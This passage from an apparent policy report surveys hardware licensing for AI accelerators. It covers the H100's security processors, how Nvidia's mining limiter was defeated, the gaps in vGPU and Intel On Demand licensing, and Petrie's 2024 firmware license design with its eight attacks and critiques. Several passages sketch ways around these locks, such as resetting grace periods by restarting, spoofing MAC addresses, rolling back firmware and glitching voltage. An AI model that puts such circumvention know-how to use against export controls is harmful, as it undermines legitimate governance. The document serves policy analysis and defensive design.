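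These tests assume Nvidia's threat model, which excludes availability and attacks that open the chip package. The model does include attackers who rewrite the GPU's firmware ROM, move the GPU to another virtual machine or use the server's management controller. The H100 does not encrypt its memory, but the memory chips are in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer like the one used in TEE.fail. Nvidia considers the memory safe from everyday physical attack tools.

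The H100's independent security certification gives only modest assurance about physical attacks. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia through the process, reports a FIPS 140-3 rating of Level 2. That level requires tampering to leave evidence but does not require the device to respond, so it does little against an owner whose hardware no one inspects.

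### What Blackwell and Vera change

Blackwell, the generation after the H100, mainly improves confidentiality. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory and NVLink, though no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode at the time. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list confidential mode on the B200 as generally available, with one GPU per virtual machine and the same kind of staging buffer. Gu and colleagues report that the Linux kernel gained initial support for a more direct encrypted link in February 2026.

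The startup sequence may also have changed. On the H100, the FSP starts the GSP. Gu and colleagues found code in Nvidia's driver that lets SEC2 do this from Blackwell onward, but the kernel documentation describes the FSP as starting the GSP on both generations, with no role for SEC2. Nvidia may support both routes.

Neither change gives a license issuer control over the mode. The kernel documentation lists confidential computing among the settings that software can change through the FSP without a firmware update, on both the H100 and Blackwell.

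sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* records that a cryptographic module for the Platform Security Controller (PSC) in Vera, the processor that Nvidia pairs with Rubin GPUs, joined the queue for FIPS 140-3 certification in August 2026. *NVIDIA Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (Nvidia, 2025) defines the PSC as the security engine built into some Nvidia devices. The entry is for the host processor, not the Rubin GPU.

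### Which parts a license could use

The H100 has many of the parts that a license check needs, but the public evidence is uneven.

| Part of a license check | Public evidence on the H100 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying signatures | The startup processors already verify signed firmware | Whether this can resist disturbed voltage |
| Chip identity | A unique private key in fuses, with a certificate | Which processors can use the key |
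| Rollback protection | Nvidia's product brief attributes it to the CEC | Whether it covers the firmware that comes with the driver |
| Counting used licenses | Nvidia can burn some fuses after the GPU has left the factory | How many fuses are free, and which processors can burn them |
| Generating nonces | The GPU sets up encrypted sessions, which require random numbers | Whether an owner could make the numbers repeat |
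| Metering use | The GPU has performance counters, but confidential mode disables them | Whether there is a meter that the owner cannot change |
| Keeping time | None for a clock that runs without power | Whether such a clock exists |
| Stopping work | Startup requires signed firmware, and SEC2 can reset the GPU | Whether a security processor can stop busy compute cores |

Petrie reasons that rollback protection requires permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite, so the H100 must have some. How much of it is free is unclear, but he guesses tens or hundreds of bits. At one bit per license, ninety-day licenses would need about 21 bits over five years, while daily licenses would not fit. With a hundred free bits, each license would have to last about eighteen days, so a company that lost its permission could keep using the chip for up to eighteen days.

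Fuses can change after a GPU is sold. According to Nvidia's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory*, some GPUs of the H100's generation burn fuses during diagnostics before a return for repair, permanently disabling a faulty memory channel. The burned fuses changed the GPU's measurements, and drivers before version r550.127.05 failed to recognize the repaired GPUs as genuine. A license counter in fuses could cause the same problem unless Nvidia left it out of the measurements or made the verifier accept every valid count.

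Rollback protection is also hard to assess from outside. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that customers who run Secure AI on firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. That might mean that the hardware blocks the older versions, or only that Nvidia will not help customers install them. If the rollback counter is in the CEC, the owner might bypass it by replacing that chip with one from a board that never received the update. Ampere boards without a CEC still had rollback protection, so at least that generation could provide it on the GPU itself.

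The greatest uncertainty is whether any of these processors can stop a GPU that is already working. A license check during startup could keep the GPU from being used, but data centers can leave GPUs running for months, so a later check would have to interrupt a running job. The GSP may not be well placed to do this because it communicates only with the kernel driver, and Gu and colleagues found that CUDA mostly launches programs without going through that driver. This suggests that once the GSP has set up the GPU, work can start without its approval.

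A cruder method would be for SEC2 to reset the GPU when a license lapsed. Nvidia's patents indicate that SEC2 can reset the GPU, which deletes the session keys and wipes the memory. The GSP's firmware could then refuse to finish startup without a new license. Honest owners would need a warning in time to save their work. But the patents describe the reset as protection for confidential data, and it is unclear whether SEC2 can start one unprompted, in ordinary mode, while the compute cores are busy. Outside researchers cannot easily find out, because the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

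According to Gu and colleagues, the 2018 research design Graviton modified the GPU's command processor, the unit that reads each launch instruction and configures the compute cores. A license check there could refuse the next program without resetting the GPU, although a program already running might continue until it finished. Graviton's designers could evaluate it only by emulation because Nvidia's hardware is closed. SAGE, a later design, avoids hardware changes by having an SGX enclave on the host verify the GPU. A licensing scheme built on SAGE would again be exposed to the weaknesses of the host's TEE.

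## Three locks already sold: Nvidia's mining limiter, vGPU licenses and Intel On Demand

Outsiders cannot test a license check on the H100, but vendors have already sold processors with some of their capabilities locked. Nvidia slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming GPUs in 2021, and it sells companies licenses to share a GPU among virtual machines. Intel sold server processors with dormant features that customers could pay to activate. All three locks had to work on hardware in the buyer's possession.

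### A speed limit for miners

In early 2021, miners of Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, earned coins by computing hashes as fast as they could. Gaming GPUs were good at this, and miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any.

Nvidia therefore built a limiter into the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February 2021. The card's drivers detect specific attributes of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate, the number of hashes per second, by around 50 percent, as Wuebbling (2021) explains in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. Nvidia later sold cards with the limiter under the label "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR).

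The company also launched a separate line of mining processors, the CMP, which cannot drive a screen. Ryan Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, notes that they sold at higher prices. Keeping gaming cards out of mines would also let Nvidia avoid a glut of used cards when the boom ended, like the one in 2018.

If the limiter had existed only in the driver, miners could easily have removed it by editing the driver. On 19 February, Nvidia spokesman Brian Del Rizzo, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter*, said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter. The card checked signatures, so it would reject a driver or firmware that a miner had modified.

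### Nvidia lifts its own limit

Nvidia caused the limiter to fail within three weeks. It released driver 470.05 to developers and Windows testers, and two German news sites found that an RTX 3060 with this driver mined at full speed. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, quotes Nvidia's explanation that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations.

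The handshake did not block the driver, because the driver carried a genuine Nvidia signature. Nvidia withdrew the file, but people already had copies and the driver had no expiry date, so Smith expected miners to be able to use it indefinitely. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because some other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the motherboard.

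Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that driver 466.27 brought the limiter back. A miner with an older card and a copy of 470.05 had no reason to install it, so from mid-May 2021 Nvidia also shipped new cards whose firmware required a minimum driver version, 466.71 for the limited RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti.

This was rollback protection, and it came too late for the cards already sold. Comparing version numbers alone would not have kept the faulty driver off the new cards, because its number, 470.05, is higher than 466.71. Nvidia would have needed another way to block it. A license issuer could reduce the risk of such an accident by signing internal test builds with a separate key that chips sold to customers do not accept.

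### From half speed to full speed

Miners then found their own ways around the new version. The table gives the launch date and, for later events, the dates of the news reports.

| Date | Who changed the limit | Cards | Share of full mining speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | Nvidia launches the limiter | RTX 3060 | About 50% |
| 16 March 2021 | Nvidia, by accident | RTX 3060, in some configurations | 100% |
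| 15 August 2021 | NBMiner | Limited RTX 30-series cards | 68–70% |
| 8 May 2022 | NiceHash | All limited cards except two newer models | 100% |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash | The two newer models | 90% |
| 13 October 2022 | Nvidia, on purpose | Limited RTX 30-series cards | 100% |

In August 2021, the mining program NBMiner introduced a partial workaround for Nvidia's limiter, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). It ran on Windows and Linux with Nvidia's latest drivers at the time, according to Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*, and the developer recommended 68 percent of unrestricted mining speed as the most stable setting. An RTX 3060 Ti that could compute about 60 million hashes a second without the limiter, and half that with it, could now reach 41 million. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining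 30 percent or so of the card's capacity to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time.

In February 2022 a hacking group called LAPSUS$ stole about a terabyte of data from Nvidia, including source code for drivers and firmware. TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022) reports that the group claimed to have a complete bypass for the second version of the limiter and offered it for sale. Whether or not the claim was true, the theft exposed a weakness of any lock that works by detection, because anyone who can read the detector's rules can look for ways to stay within them. Reading the code of a signature check helps an attacker much less, because the private key is stored elsewhere.

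NiceHash, a large supplier of mining software, produced the full unlock. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports that it was independently confirmed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that an RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 million hashes a second to between 108 and 110 million. A 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 stayed at about 65 million because it had a third version of the limiter, which Nvidia had introduced that year. Eleven days later, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that NiceHash had removed most of that version's restriction too. The second version had lasted just under a year, and the third lost most of its effect in less than five months.

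NiceHash published little about its method, but its mining programs were ordinary software running on top of Nvidia's own drivers. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) lists driver 512.15 or newer as a requirement. The developers apparently found a way to mine without triggering the limiter or replacing the driver or firmware. The handshake that protected the limiter from removal may have worked exactly as Nvidia described throughout, but mining did not require authorization from the limiter.

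Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that Nvidia's driver 522.25 dropped the limiter about a month later, with no mention in the release notes. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test with Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, in which the new driver raised the rate from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second. The driver removed the limit even on cards with the stricter firmware, so anyone able to sign a driver, including a thief with Nvidia's signing key, could have lifted it on every card.

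### Recognizing a workload or stopping a chip

A GPU receives arithmetic and memory operations with no label showing what they are for, so the limiter had to detect mining from the pattern of operations. Ethereum mining was easy to recognize. Smith notes that its speed depended on memory bandwidth and that it consisted almost entirely of reads and writes at random addresses, unlike games and even other computing work. In his testing, the limiter never slowed anything else.

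The detector could still miss a miner, or slow down a game and anger the customers it was meant to help. The second mistake would have hurt Nvidia more, which was a reason to set the detector cautiously and let some mining go undetected. Miners could also experiment in private as often as they liked, and use changes in the hash rate to tell whether the detector had reacted.

The limiter also covered only the algorithms Nvidia had thought to include. PC Gamer reports that some currencies with algorithms like Ethereum's ran slowly too, but others ran at full speed. Nvidia could have added more algorithms to the list, but that would have increased the risk of slowing legitimate programs by mistake.

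Detecting a forbidden AI workload would be much harder than detecting mining. An Ethereum miner had to compute exactly the hashes the network prescribed, or the network would reject the result. A company training an AI model can change the algorithm, the order of operations, the number format or the batch size and still end up with a useful model. The same matrix multiplications appear in scientific simulation and in running a finished model. A rule such as "no training runs above a certain size" would require the chip to tell training from these other uses while an engineer with full control of the software tried to make them look alike.

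A usage license that switches off the whole chip avoids the problem because it applies whatever the chip is computing, so the owner gains nothing by disguising a training run as a weather simulation. A meter that counts total operations has the same advantage. To evade either control, the owner has to attack the signature check, the meter or the throttle.

Such a license also stops innocent work. Nvidia could not have used it against miners, because the limiter was meant to let the same card run games at full speed. It suits an issuer who wants to cut off a particular owner, such as the company in the opening example that resold part of its shipment. Enforcing an agreement that banned only some kinds of training would require either the chip or inspectors to recognize workloads.

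### vGPU licenses: a one-day lease from a server

Nvidia's virtual GPU (vGPU) software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines. Nvidia sells licenses for different uses, including office programs, engineering workstations and AI. Most of these licenses have a lease that expires, which makes them closer to a usage license than the mining limiter was.

Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16 of the software describes how a virtual machine gets its license. An administrator first installs a configuration file on the machine. When the machine starts, it contacts a license server over the network and borrows a license from the customer's pool. Either Nvidia runs the server or the customer runs it on its own premises. The machine returns the license when it shuts down.

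The lease lasts one day by default, and the virtual machine must renew it before it expires. If the connection fails, the machine can keep working until then. On Windows, an administrator can set the lease to last from 10 minutes to 7 days through a setting on the virtual machine.

A machine that starts without a license loses performance in stages.

| Time since start without a license | Graphics | Programs that use CUDA |
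|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames a second | Reduced performance |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames a second | Stop working |

The detailed limits come from the release 16 guide. Nvidia's guide for release 20 keeps the 20-minute and 24-hour stages, and Nvidia updated its licensing documentation in November 2026. vGPU for Compute, the version for AI work, is stricter. According to Nvidia's *Licensing* page, an unlicensed machine has 20 minutes before the software reduces its computing performance to an idle level. The same happens to a licensed machine that loses contact with the server, once its grace period expires. Full performance returns as soon as the machine gets a valid license.

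Under these rules, a brief network failure does not harm honest customers, and users notice the slowdown before their programs stop. An accelerator license could likewise slow the chip gradually as expiry approached, giving the owner time to save a training run. But any grace period also lets a dishonest owner use the chip without a valid license.

### What a software check leaves open

Nvidia's guides describe this license enforcement as software. The driver and an accompanying service request the license and apply the limits, and both run inside a virtual machine that the customer administers. The documented procedure doesn't use any of the H100's security processors. A customer with enough skill could try to alter the check or imitate the license server.

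An adversary could exploit even the documented settings. The server normally identifies a virtual machine by its MAC address, a number assigned to a network adapter. An administrator can choose which address the machine uses, so several machines could appear to the server as one.

The stages are also timed from when the virtual machine starts and loads the driver, which suggests that restarting resets the count. If so, an unlicensed machine could restart after every 20 minutes of use and, if each restart took two minutes, have full performance about 91 percent of the time. Restarting would gain the owner nothing under Petrie's proposed allowance, which begins at zero whenever the chip powers on. Nvidia may have safeguards that its guides leave out, but it would have little need of them, since few companies would accept office computers that restart three times an hour.

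Nvidia does not check licenses for many uses. Several ways of giving a machine a whole GPU for ordinary office programs are "EULA only", meaning that the license agreement is the only enforcement. Nvidia's status tool then shows the product as licensed even though no license has been checked out. For one kind of vGPU that serves many users at once, every user needs a license but the software checks only one.

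The owner can also avoid the license check by running the GPU without vGPU software. The owner then can't divide it among virtual machines, which would be a problem for a cloud provider. A company training a large model needs entire GPUs anyway. The check therefore controls a software feature and doesn't restrict the processor itself, much like the disc licenses that relied on Intel's SGX.

Nvidia can accept these gaps because its customers are companies that sign contracts, buy support and have something to lose in a lawsuit, so they fit the minimally adversarial context in the CNAS report. The license server mainly keeps them from using more licenses than they bought. An owner who had smuggled the GPUs would have no contract with Nvidia.

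### Intel On Demand: features that turn on for good

Intel built the license check into the processor. It introduced On Demand, first known as Software Defined Silicon, with its fourth-generation Xeon server processors in 2023. Some of these processors shipped with circuits for tasks such as compression, encryption and moving data turned off, and the customer could pay to activate them later.

According to the Linux kernel's documentation, software installs a purchase by first writing a certificate containing an authentication key to the processor's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. The software then writes a signed activation file, which the On Demand hardware verifies with the key before changing the processor's configuration. Each file works on only one processor, so a customer cannot reuse it on others. The feature becomes fully available after a cold reboot,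 which powers the machine off completely.

Intel On Demand comes much closer to a hardware license than Nvidia's two schemes. The operating system only delivers the files, and an owner who controls the software still cannot forge a signature. The processor does not need a server once the activation is in its memory. The main gap is that the activation need not expire.

Adding an expiry date to the On Demand certificate would not be enough to make a license lapse. On Demand can read the same stored file at every start, and a usage license has to prevent this kind of replay. The processor would also have to disable the feature while running. If disabling it required a cold reboot, as activation does, the owner could delay it by leaving the machine on.

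On Demand includes a meter. The kernel documentation describes a certificate from which software can read how much the activated features have been used. This suits billing for past use, but an accelerator enforcing a usage license would also have to act on the reading and stop itself.

A Xeon without an activation still works as an ordinary processor, so Intel could leave the extra circuits off without harming anyone. An accelerator maker could apply the same method to the compute cores, shipping them inactive until a license arrived, but any fault in license delivery would then stop the whole chip.

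Intel appears to have wound the program down. Phoronix, a Linux news site, reported in late 2025 that Intel had archived the public repository for the On Demand software. Features that customers have already activated should keep working, because the permission is stored in the processor. Owners may no longer be able to buy features they have not yet activated.

No one appears to have published a way to activate an On Demand feature without Intel's signature. The check may be strong, or few people may have had a reason to attack it. Disturbing the voltage during the signature check, as researchers did to AMD's processors, would be an obvious method to try.

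### What it was worth to break each one

The mining limiter had the most determined opponents, miners who could earn more by defeating it. According to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner*, the card earned about $3.25 a day at 41 million hashes a second. At the same earnings per hash, it would have earned about $4.75 a day without the limiter and $2.40 with it. The limiter cost a miner some $870 a year, on a card selling for around $940 at the time.

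| | Limited RTX 3060 Ti, August 2021 | Accelerator with a lapsed license |
|---|---|---|
| What the lock takes away | Half the mining speed | All computing |
| Value of removing it, per chip | About $870 a year | About $30,000 |
| Value for 10,000 chips | About $8.7 million a year | About $300 million |
| What the owner can do instead | Mine another currency, or sell the card to a gamer | Sell the chip, if anyone will buy it locked |

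The accelerator figures use the same assumed value per chip as the earlier example of 10,000 accelerators. The gain per chip is about 35 times what a miner gained in a year by removing the limiter. Mining also became less profitable as the attacks went on. By May 2022, an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day, and Tom's Hardware estimated that the card would take nearly a year to pay for itself. Developers still finished the unlock, four months before Ethereum's switch made it useless.

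The developers of mining programs had an advantage that an accelerator's owner might lack. A program that worked on one card worked on every card of the same type, so they could spread the cost of the research over all their users, with almost no cost for each extra card. A flaw in the firmware of an accelerator's license check would give the owner the same advantage, and the owner's fleet alone would be large enough to justify the cost of finding it.

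Attackers had much less to gain from breaking the other two locks. Breaking a vGPU license saves a company the license fee, but it risks a lawsuit and the loss of Nvidia's support. Breaking On Demand would have saved the fee for activating a few extra circuits, and a customer who wanted them could choose a Xeon model that already had them active. Neither product's record is good evidence of how long a similar check would last on an accelerator whose owner needed to keep it running.

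## Offline licensing by firmware update: the 2024 design for existing accelerators

In January 2024, two American policy institutes proposed a lock that would shut down a whole accelerator when its license lapsed, which none of the three commercial locks could do. One of them, CNAS, described a hardened security module for every high-performance data-center chip. The module would check that the chip ran valid, current firmware and, where required, that it held an operating license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip, so owners would have to install security fixes to keep using their chips.

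*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND Corporation report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, divided the problem into licenses, meters and throttles. It considered meters that could distinguish between kinds of work. A list that O'Gara and colleagues adapted from the report associates heavy traffic between chips with jobs spread over many accelerators, and use of the integer units with fast matrix multiplication. A license could limit one of these without limiting the others.

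Both reports surveyed the field without specifying a license in detail. In April 2024, James Petrie published the simplest complete design he could devise, intended for chipmakers to send as a firmware update to accelerators they had already sold. CNAS had also suggested starting with a firmware update, for exports to countries where buyers were likely to divert the chips.

### What the firmware does

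A license in this design is a small signed file containing the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and its own ID. Petrie's example allows one chip 10¹⁵ cycles. The firmware includes the regulator's public key, so if an owner replaced the key, the chipmaker's signature on the firmware would become invalid and secure boot would reject the firmware.

After secure boot, the chip works through a short loop.

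1. The firmware looks in permanent memory for a license. It accepts one only if the chip's identity matches, the license number is higher than any the chip has used, the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example) and the signature is valid.
2. If it finds none, it reports an error, requests a license and refuses to compute anything.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the license number and then adds the allowed cycles to a meter.
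4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

The chip records the license before granting the cycles, so an owner gains nothing by cutting the power between the two steps. The chip could also store several licenses in advance, so a new one takes over without interrupting a job.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been in use. He only wanted to turn chips on or off, so he did not need a meter that recognized workloads. An owner who slows the clock gains no extra computing, because the chip also does less work each second. But a license measured in cycles has no expiry date, since a chip running at half speed takes twice as long to use it up and a chip in storage does not use it at all.

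To get licenses, an owner would send the chips' identity numbers to the regulator through a web portal or by email. The regulator could ask who the owner was, where the chips were and what they were for. It would then sign the licenses, and the chipmaker could distribute them from its existing servers. Petrie thinks chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a license, because they might approve questionable customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them.

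### How long a hundred fuses last

Suppose the chip runs at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second. A license for 10¹⁵ cycles then lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

which is about 6.8 days. Each license also uses up one eFuse. Suppose again that the chip has 100 of them to spare. With weekly licenses of this size, the fuses would run out after 681 days of continuous use, less than two years.

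For 100 fuses to last five years, each license would have to cover 18 days, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles. No encoding of the count could get more than 100 licenses from 100 bits, because each new license has to change at least one bit and no bit can change back.

Restarts make the problem worse, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. Saving it would require permanent memory that the firmware could rewrite but the owner could not, and Petrie does not assume that existing chips have any. Every restart therefore uses a new license and a new fuse, however much of the old license was left.

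| Restarts | Fuses used, with 18-day licenses | How long 100 fuses last |
|---|---|---|
| None | One every 18 days | 5 years |
| Every 30 days | Two every 30 days | 4.1 years |
| Every week | One a week | 1.9 years |
| Every day | One a day | 100 days |

The original 6.8-day license would suit weekly maintenance especially poorly. It would run out about four and a half hours before each restart, so the chip would use two fuses a week and exhaust 100 fuses in less than a year.

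When the last fuse is blown, the chip can no longer record that it has used a license, so it must reject all licenses, or the owner could reuse the last license forever. An honest company whose servers restarted often would be left with working accelerators that it could not turn on. Longer licenses save fuses, but they also give a dishonest owner more time to use the chip after the issuer stops issuing licenses.

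### Asking for permission at each start

Petrie offers a variant for chips that lack secure memory for the record. Each time it starts, the chip generates a request containing a random nonce. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs it and sends it back. The chip checks the signature and the nonce, then runs for a set number of operations before it needs another signed request.

The license check uses up no fuses, so the chip can restart every day for years. An owner cannot collect the regulator's replies in advance, since each one answers a request that the chip has just made. The chip still needs an identity, so that the regulator knows which chip's request it is signing, and rollback protection, so that an owner cannot load older firmware that makes no request.

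The drawback is that each accelerator must contact the regulator, directly or by messenger, every time it starts. Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators and restarts each one weekly, with an allowance slightly longer than a week. The regulator receives about one request a minute on average, which is a trivial load. After a power failure, however, all 10,000 accelerators send requests at once, and none can work until it receives an answer.

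A site without an internet connection would lose the most computing time. If a courier needed six hours to carry the requests out and the replies back, the company would lose 60,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, each power failure would cost $120,000.

The variant also makes the signing key harder to protect. With numbered licenses, a regulator can sign a month's supply in one session, with several officers present, on an otherwise disconnected machine. With nonces, it has to sign within minutes at any hour, so officers cannot approve each request. They could approve a list of chips in advance and let a hardware security module sign automatically for those chips, which is roughly what Petrie means by "pre-authorized" chips. But an intruder who could add a chip to the list would get valid licenses for it.

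A chip could also combine the two methods, using nonces in normal operation and fuses only during outages. The owner would keep a few numbered licenses at the site, and 100 fuses would allow 20 emergency starts a year for five years.

### Eight ways around the lock

Petrie lists eight attacks. They fall on three different parties or parts of the system, and his defenses vary a good deal in strength.

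| Attack | Petrie's defense | What has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Load modified or older firmware | Secure boot and rollback protection | Security processor |
| Use a license twice | A permanent record of used licenses, or a nonce | Security processor |
| Use one license on many chips | A fixed identity number for each chip | Security processor |
| Tamper with the meter | Several meters that the chip compares | Circuits around the compute cores |
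| Avoid the usage check | Tie the check to operations that the chip performs often | Circuits around the compute cores |
| Disable the halt | Depends on how the chip halts | Circuits around the compute cores |
| Steal the signing key | Require several regulators to sign | License issuer and chipmaker |
| Stockpile licenses | Require proof that the chip has used its earlier licenses | License issuer, with attestation |

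Older firmware is the most immediate problem for a scheme delivered as an update. An owner has to install the new firmware and also advance the rollback counter, or he can go back to the old version. Petrie wants the chip's attestation report to include the counter's value, which the chipmaker would have to add if it is missing.

The factory can do both steps on new chips. For chips already sold, a government might compel owners to update or make the update a condition of easy approval for future purchases, or the chipmaker could make it a condition of the warranty. These measures would work on a cloud company that wants next year's accelerators, but they would have little effect on a smuggler, who has no warranty. The update would therefore mostly lock chips held by law-abiding owners. That still has some value, because a chip locked before it is stolen or illegally resold stays locked.

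The chipmaker would also have to make sure that no later release breaks the license check. If version 6 had a flaw that disabled the check and version 7 fixed it, an owner whose counter is at 5 could still install version 6, which has a genuine signature, and stay on it. The module in the CNAS proposal would prevent this by requiring current firmware, but existing chips lack one.

Petrie rejects ordinary flash memory for the record of used licenses, even if the record is signed, because the owner could restore an old copy. He prefers the kind of fuses that hold the rollback counter. This adds no new weak point, since an attacker who could reset those fuses could already load old firmware.

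The identity number has to be permanent but not secret, and the owner needs to read it to apply for a license. The H100 already has a unique key in its fuses, and a chip without one could generate a random number and store it.

A security processor can defend against these three attacks with functions that many chips already have. All three defenses depend on the chip running the chipmaker's firmware, but researchers defeated the check meant to ensure this on AMD's processors by disturbing the voltage.

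The next three attacks concern the part of the chip that does the computing, which a security processor may have little access to. Accelerators already have performance counters, but O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can control and reset them, so the license would need counters that only the firmware could reset. An owner might also interfere with the wires that carry the readings. Petrie suggests taking several readings, for instance from different clocks, and discarding the remaining allowance if they don't match. A false alarm would then use up an honest owner's license and a fuse.

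The firmware also has to compare the meter with the allowance often enough. If the owner can delay or avoid the comparison, the accelerator can keep running after the allowance is used up. Petrie would tie the comparison to operations that happen constantly and are hard to turn off. A firmware update can do this only if such operations already pass through the firmware. On the H100 they may not, since programs mostly launch without involving the processor where the check would probably run.

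Petrie says only that the defense of the halt itself depends on the implementation. His list of the hardware features the scheme needs, ranked by importance, does not include a way to stop the chip. This is the design's largest gap. A firmware update cannot add a circuit, so the chipmaker has to use whatever reset or clock control the accelerator already contains, and the owner may be able to interfere with it.

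The signing keys are kept outside the chip. Petrie would require several regulators to sign each license, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. He gives equal weight to the chipmaker's firmware key, but that key is more powerful in his design because the firmware contains the regulator's public key. Anyone who can sign firmware can replace the regulator's key or remove the license check. A dishonest employee at the chipmaker could do the same with a hidden back door. The regulator would decide who gets a license, but it would have to trust the chipmaker to keep the check in place.

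An owner who has stockpiled *k* unused 18-day licenses, besides the one in use, can run for up to (*k* + 1) × 18 days after the issuer cuts him off. If the issuer hands out 20 licenses in advance, that is about a year. The issuer can shorten this by sending a new license only after an attestation report shows that the chip has started its last one. The owner then never has more than one in reserve, and the limit falls to a little over five weeks. This conflicts with Petrie's wish to store several licenses on the chip for convenience.

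As another remedy, O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock, which would let the chip reject each license after its expiry date. The H100 is not known to have a suitable clock.

### What nobody had settled a year later

In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues, including Petrie and Kulp, still described research on licensing AI hardware as "nascent". They asked whether existing secure boot systems are good enough to protect a license, and what new weaknesses might appear when the systems are used this way. Attackers would have much more reason to study these systems once a license depended on them, so O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test the existing parts rigorously first. They add that this may be difficult without the chipmakers' cooperation. Without it, researchers could still test some methods on reprogrammable chips.

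Another design question is which quantity to meter. Metering a single quantity, such as clock cycles, is simple, but metering several would make tampering harder and would still be useful if AI developers changed their methods. A related question is how much use each license should allow. Small allowances give the issuer tighter control but require more frequent renewals.

In a large cluster, even a low renewal failure rate would cause regular interruptions. A cluster of 10,000 chips on 18-day licenses needs about 200,000 renewals a year. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, some chip in the cluster would stop unnecessarily about 20 times a year, and a large training job usually has to pause when any of its chips stops. Storing the next license early would give the operator time to fix most such failures, but a strict rule against stockpiling would prevent this.

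Who should issue the licenses is mainly a political question, but the design limits the options. O'Gara and colleagues mention licenses issued jointly by several parties, which could support an agreement between countries. They also warn that a regulator with too much power over chips could misuse it to hinder legitimate business or restrict personal freedom. In Petrie's design, a valid license request can contain only an identity number and the owner's details, and anything else the regulator asks for is a matter of policy.

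### The case for caution

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND report, has cautioned against too much enthusiasm for mechanisms of this kind. O'Gara and colleagues cite a 2024 paper he co-wrote when they warn that information companies share with a government may leak, and that changes in how developers train and run AI may change which quantities are worth measuring. A license that counts only clock cycles largely avoids both problems because it reveals little and applies to every workload, but it therefore cannot distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones.

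Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, published a more technical critique in the same month as Petrie's paper. He compares the proposals to digital rights management, which tries to stop people from copying films and games. His main concern is a memory error in the firmware, which attackers could use to unlock every chip at almost no extra cost. If they had to extract a unique key from each chip instead, the cost per chip would stay high.

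Firmware flaws of this sort are common. Rohlf notes that the code in trusted execution environments is usually written in C, a language that makes memory errors easy to commit. He expects a state to extract the firmware, search it for flaws, and try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. The chipmaker can't rely on repairing a flaw later, because whoever has the chip doesn't want the repair.

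Advocates often answer by pointing to products that already work. In a second report, in December 2024, CNAS noted that many defense and commercial products use variants of these mechanisms, including the iPhone's lock against unauthorized apps. Rohlf accepts that the iPhone's Secure Enclave has held up well, but he expects a government trying to escape export controls to spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking phones. The iPhone is therefore weak evidence that an accelerator lock would hold up, and CNAS had said in January 2024 that commercial versions need hardening before they are relied on against a determined opponent.

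A licensing mechanism doesn't have to be perfect to be useful at first. CNAS recommends introducing it in stages, with the Commerce Department permitting exports to riskier destinations as the chips' security features improve. Meanwhile, the government would pay outside researchers to attack the chips, starting with a public prize for finding flaws in those already on sale. Petrie also proposes independent testing, along with a bug bounty that the chipmaker would fund if the law allows it. As an alternative incentive, the government could relax export controls on chips in which nobody finds a serious flaw.

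Petrie argues that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The cheap voltage attacks on AMD's processors are evidence against this, though Nvidia's countermeasures may make the H100 harder to attack.

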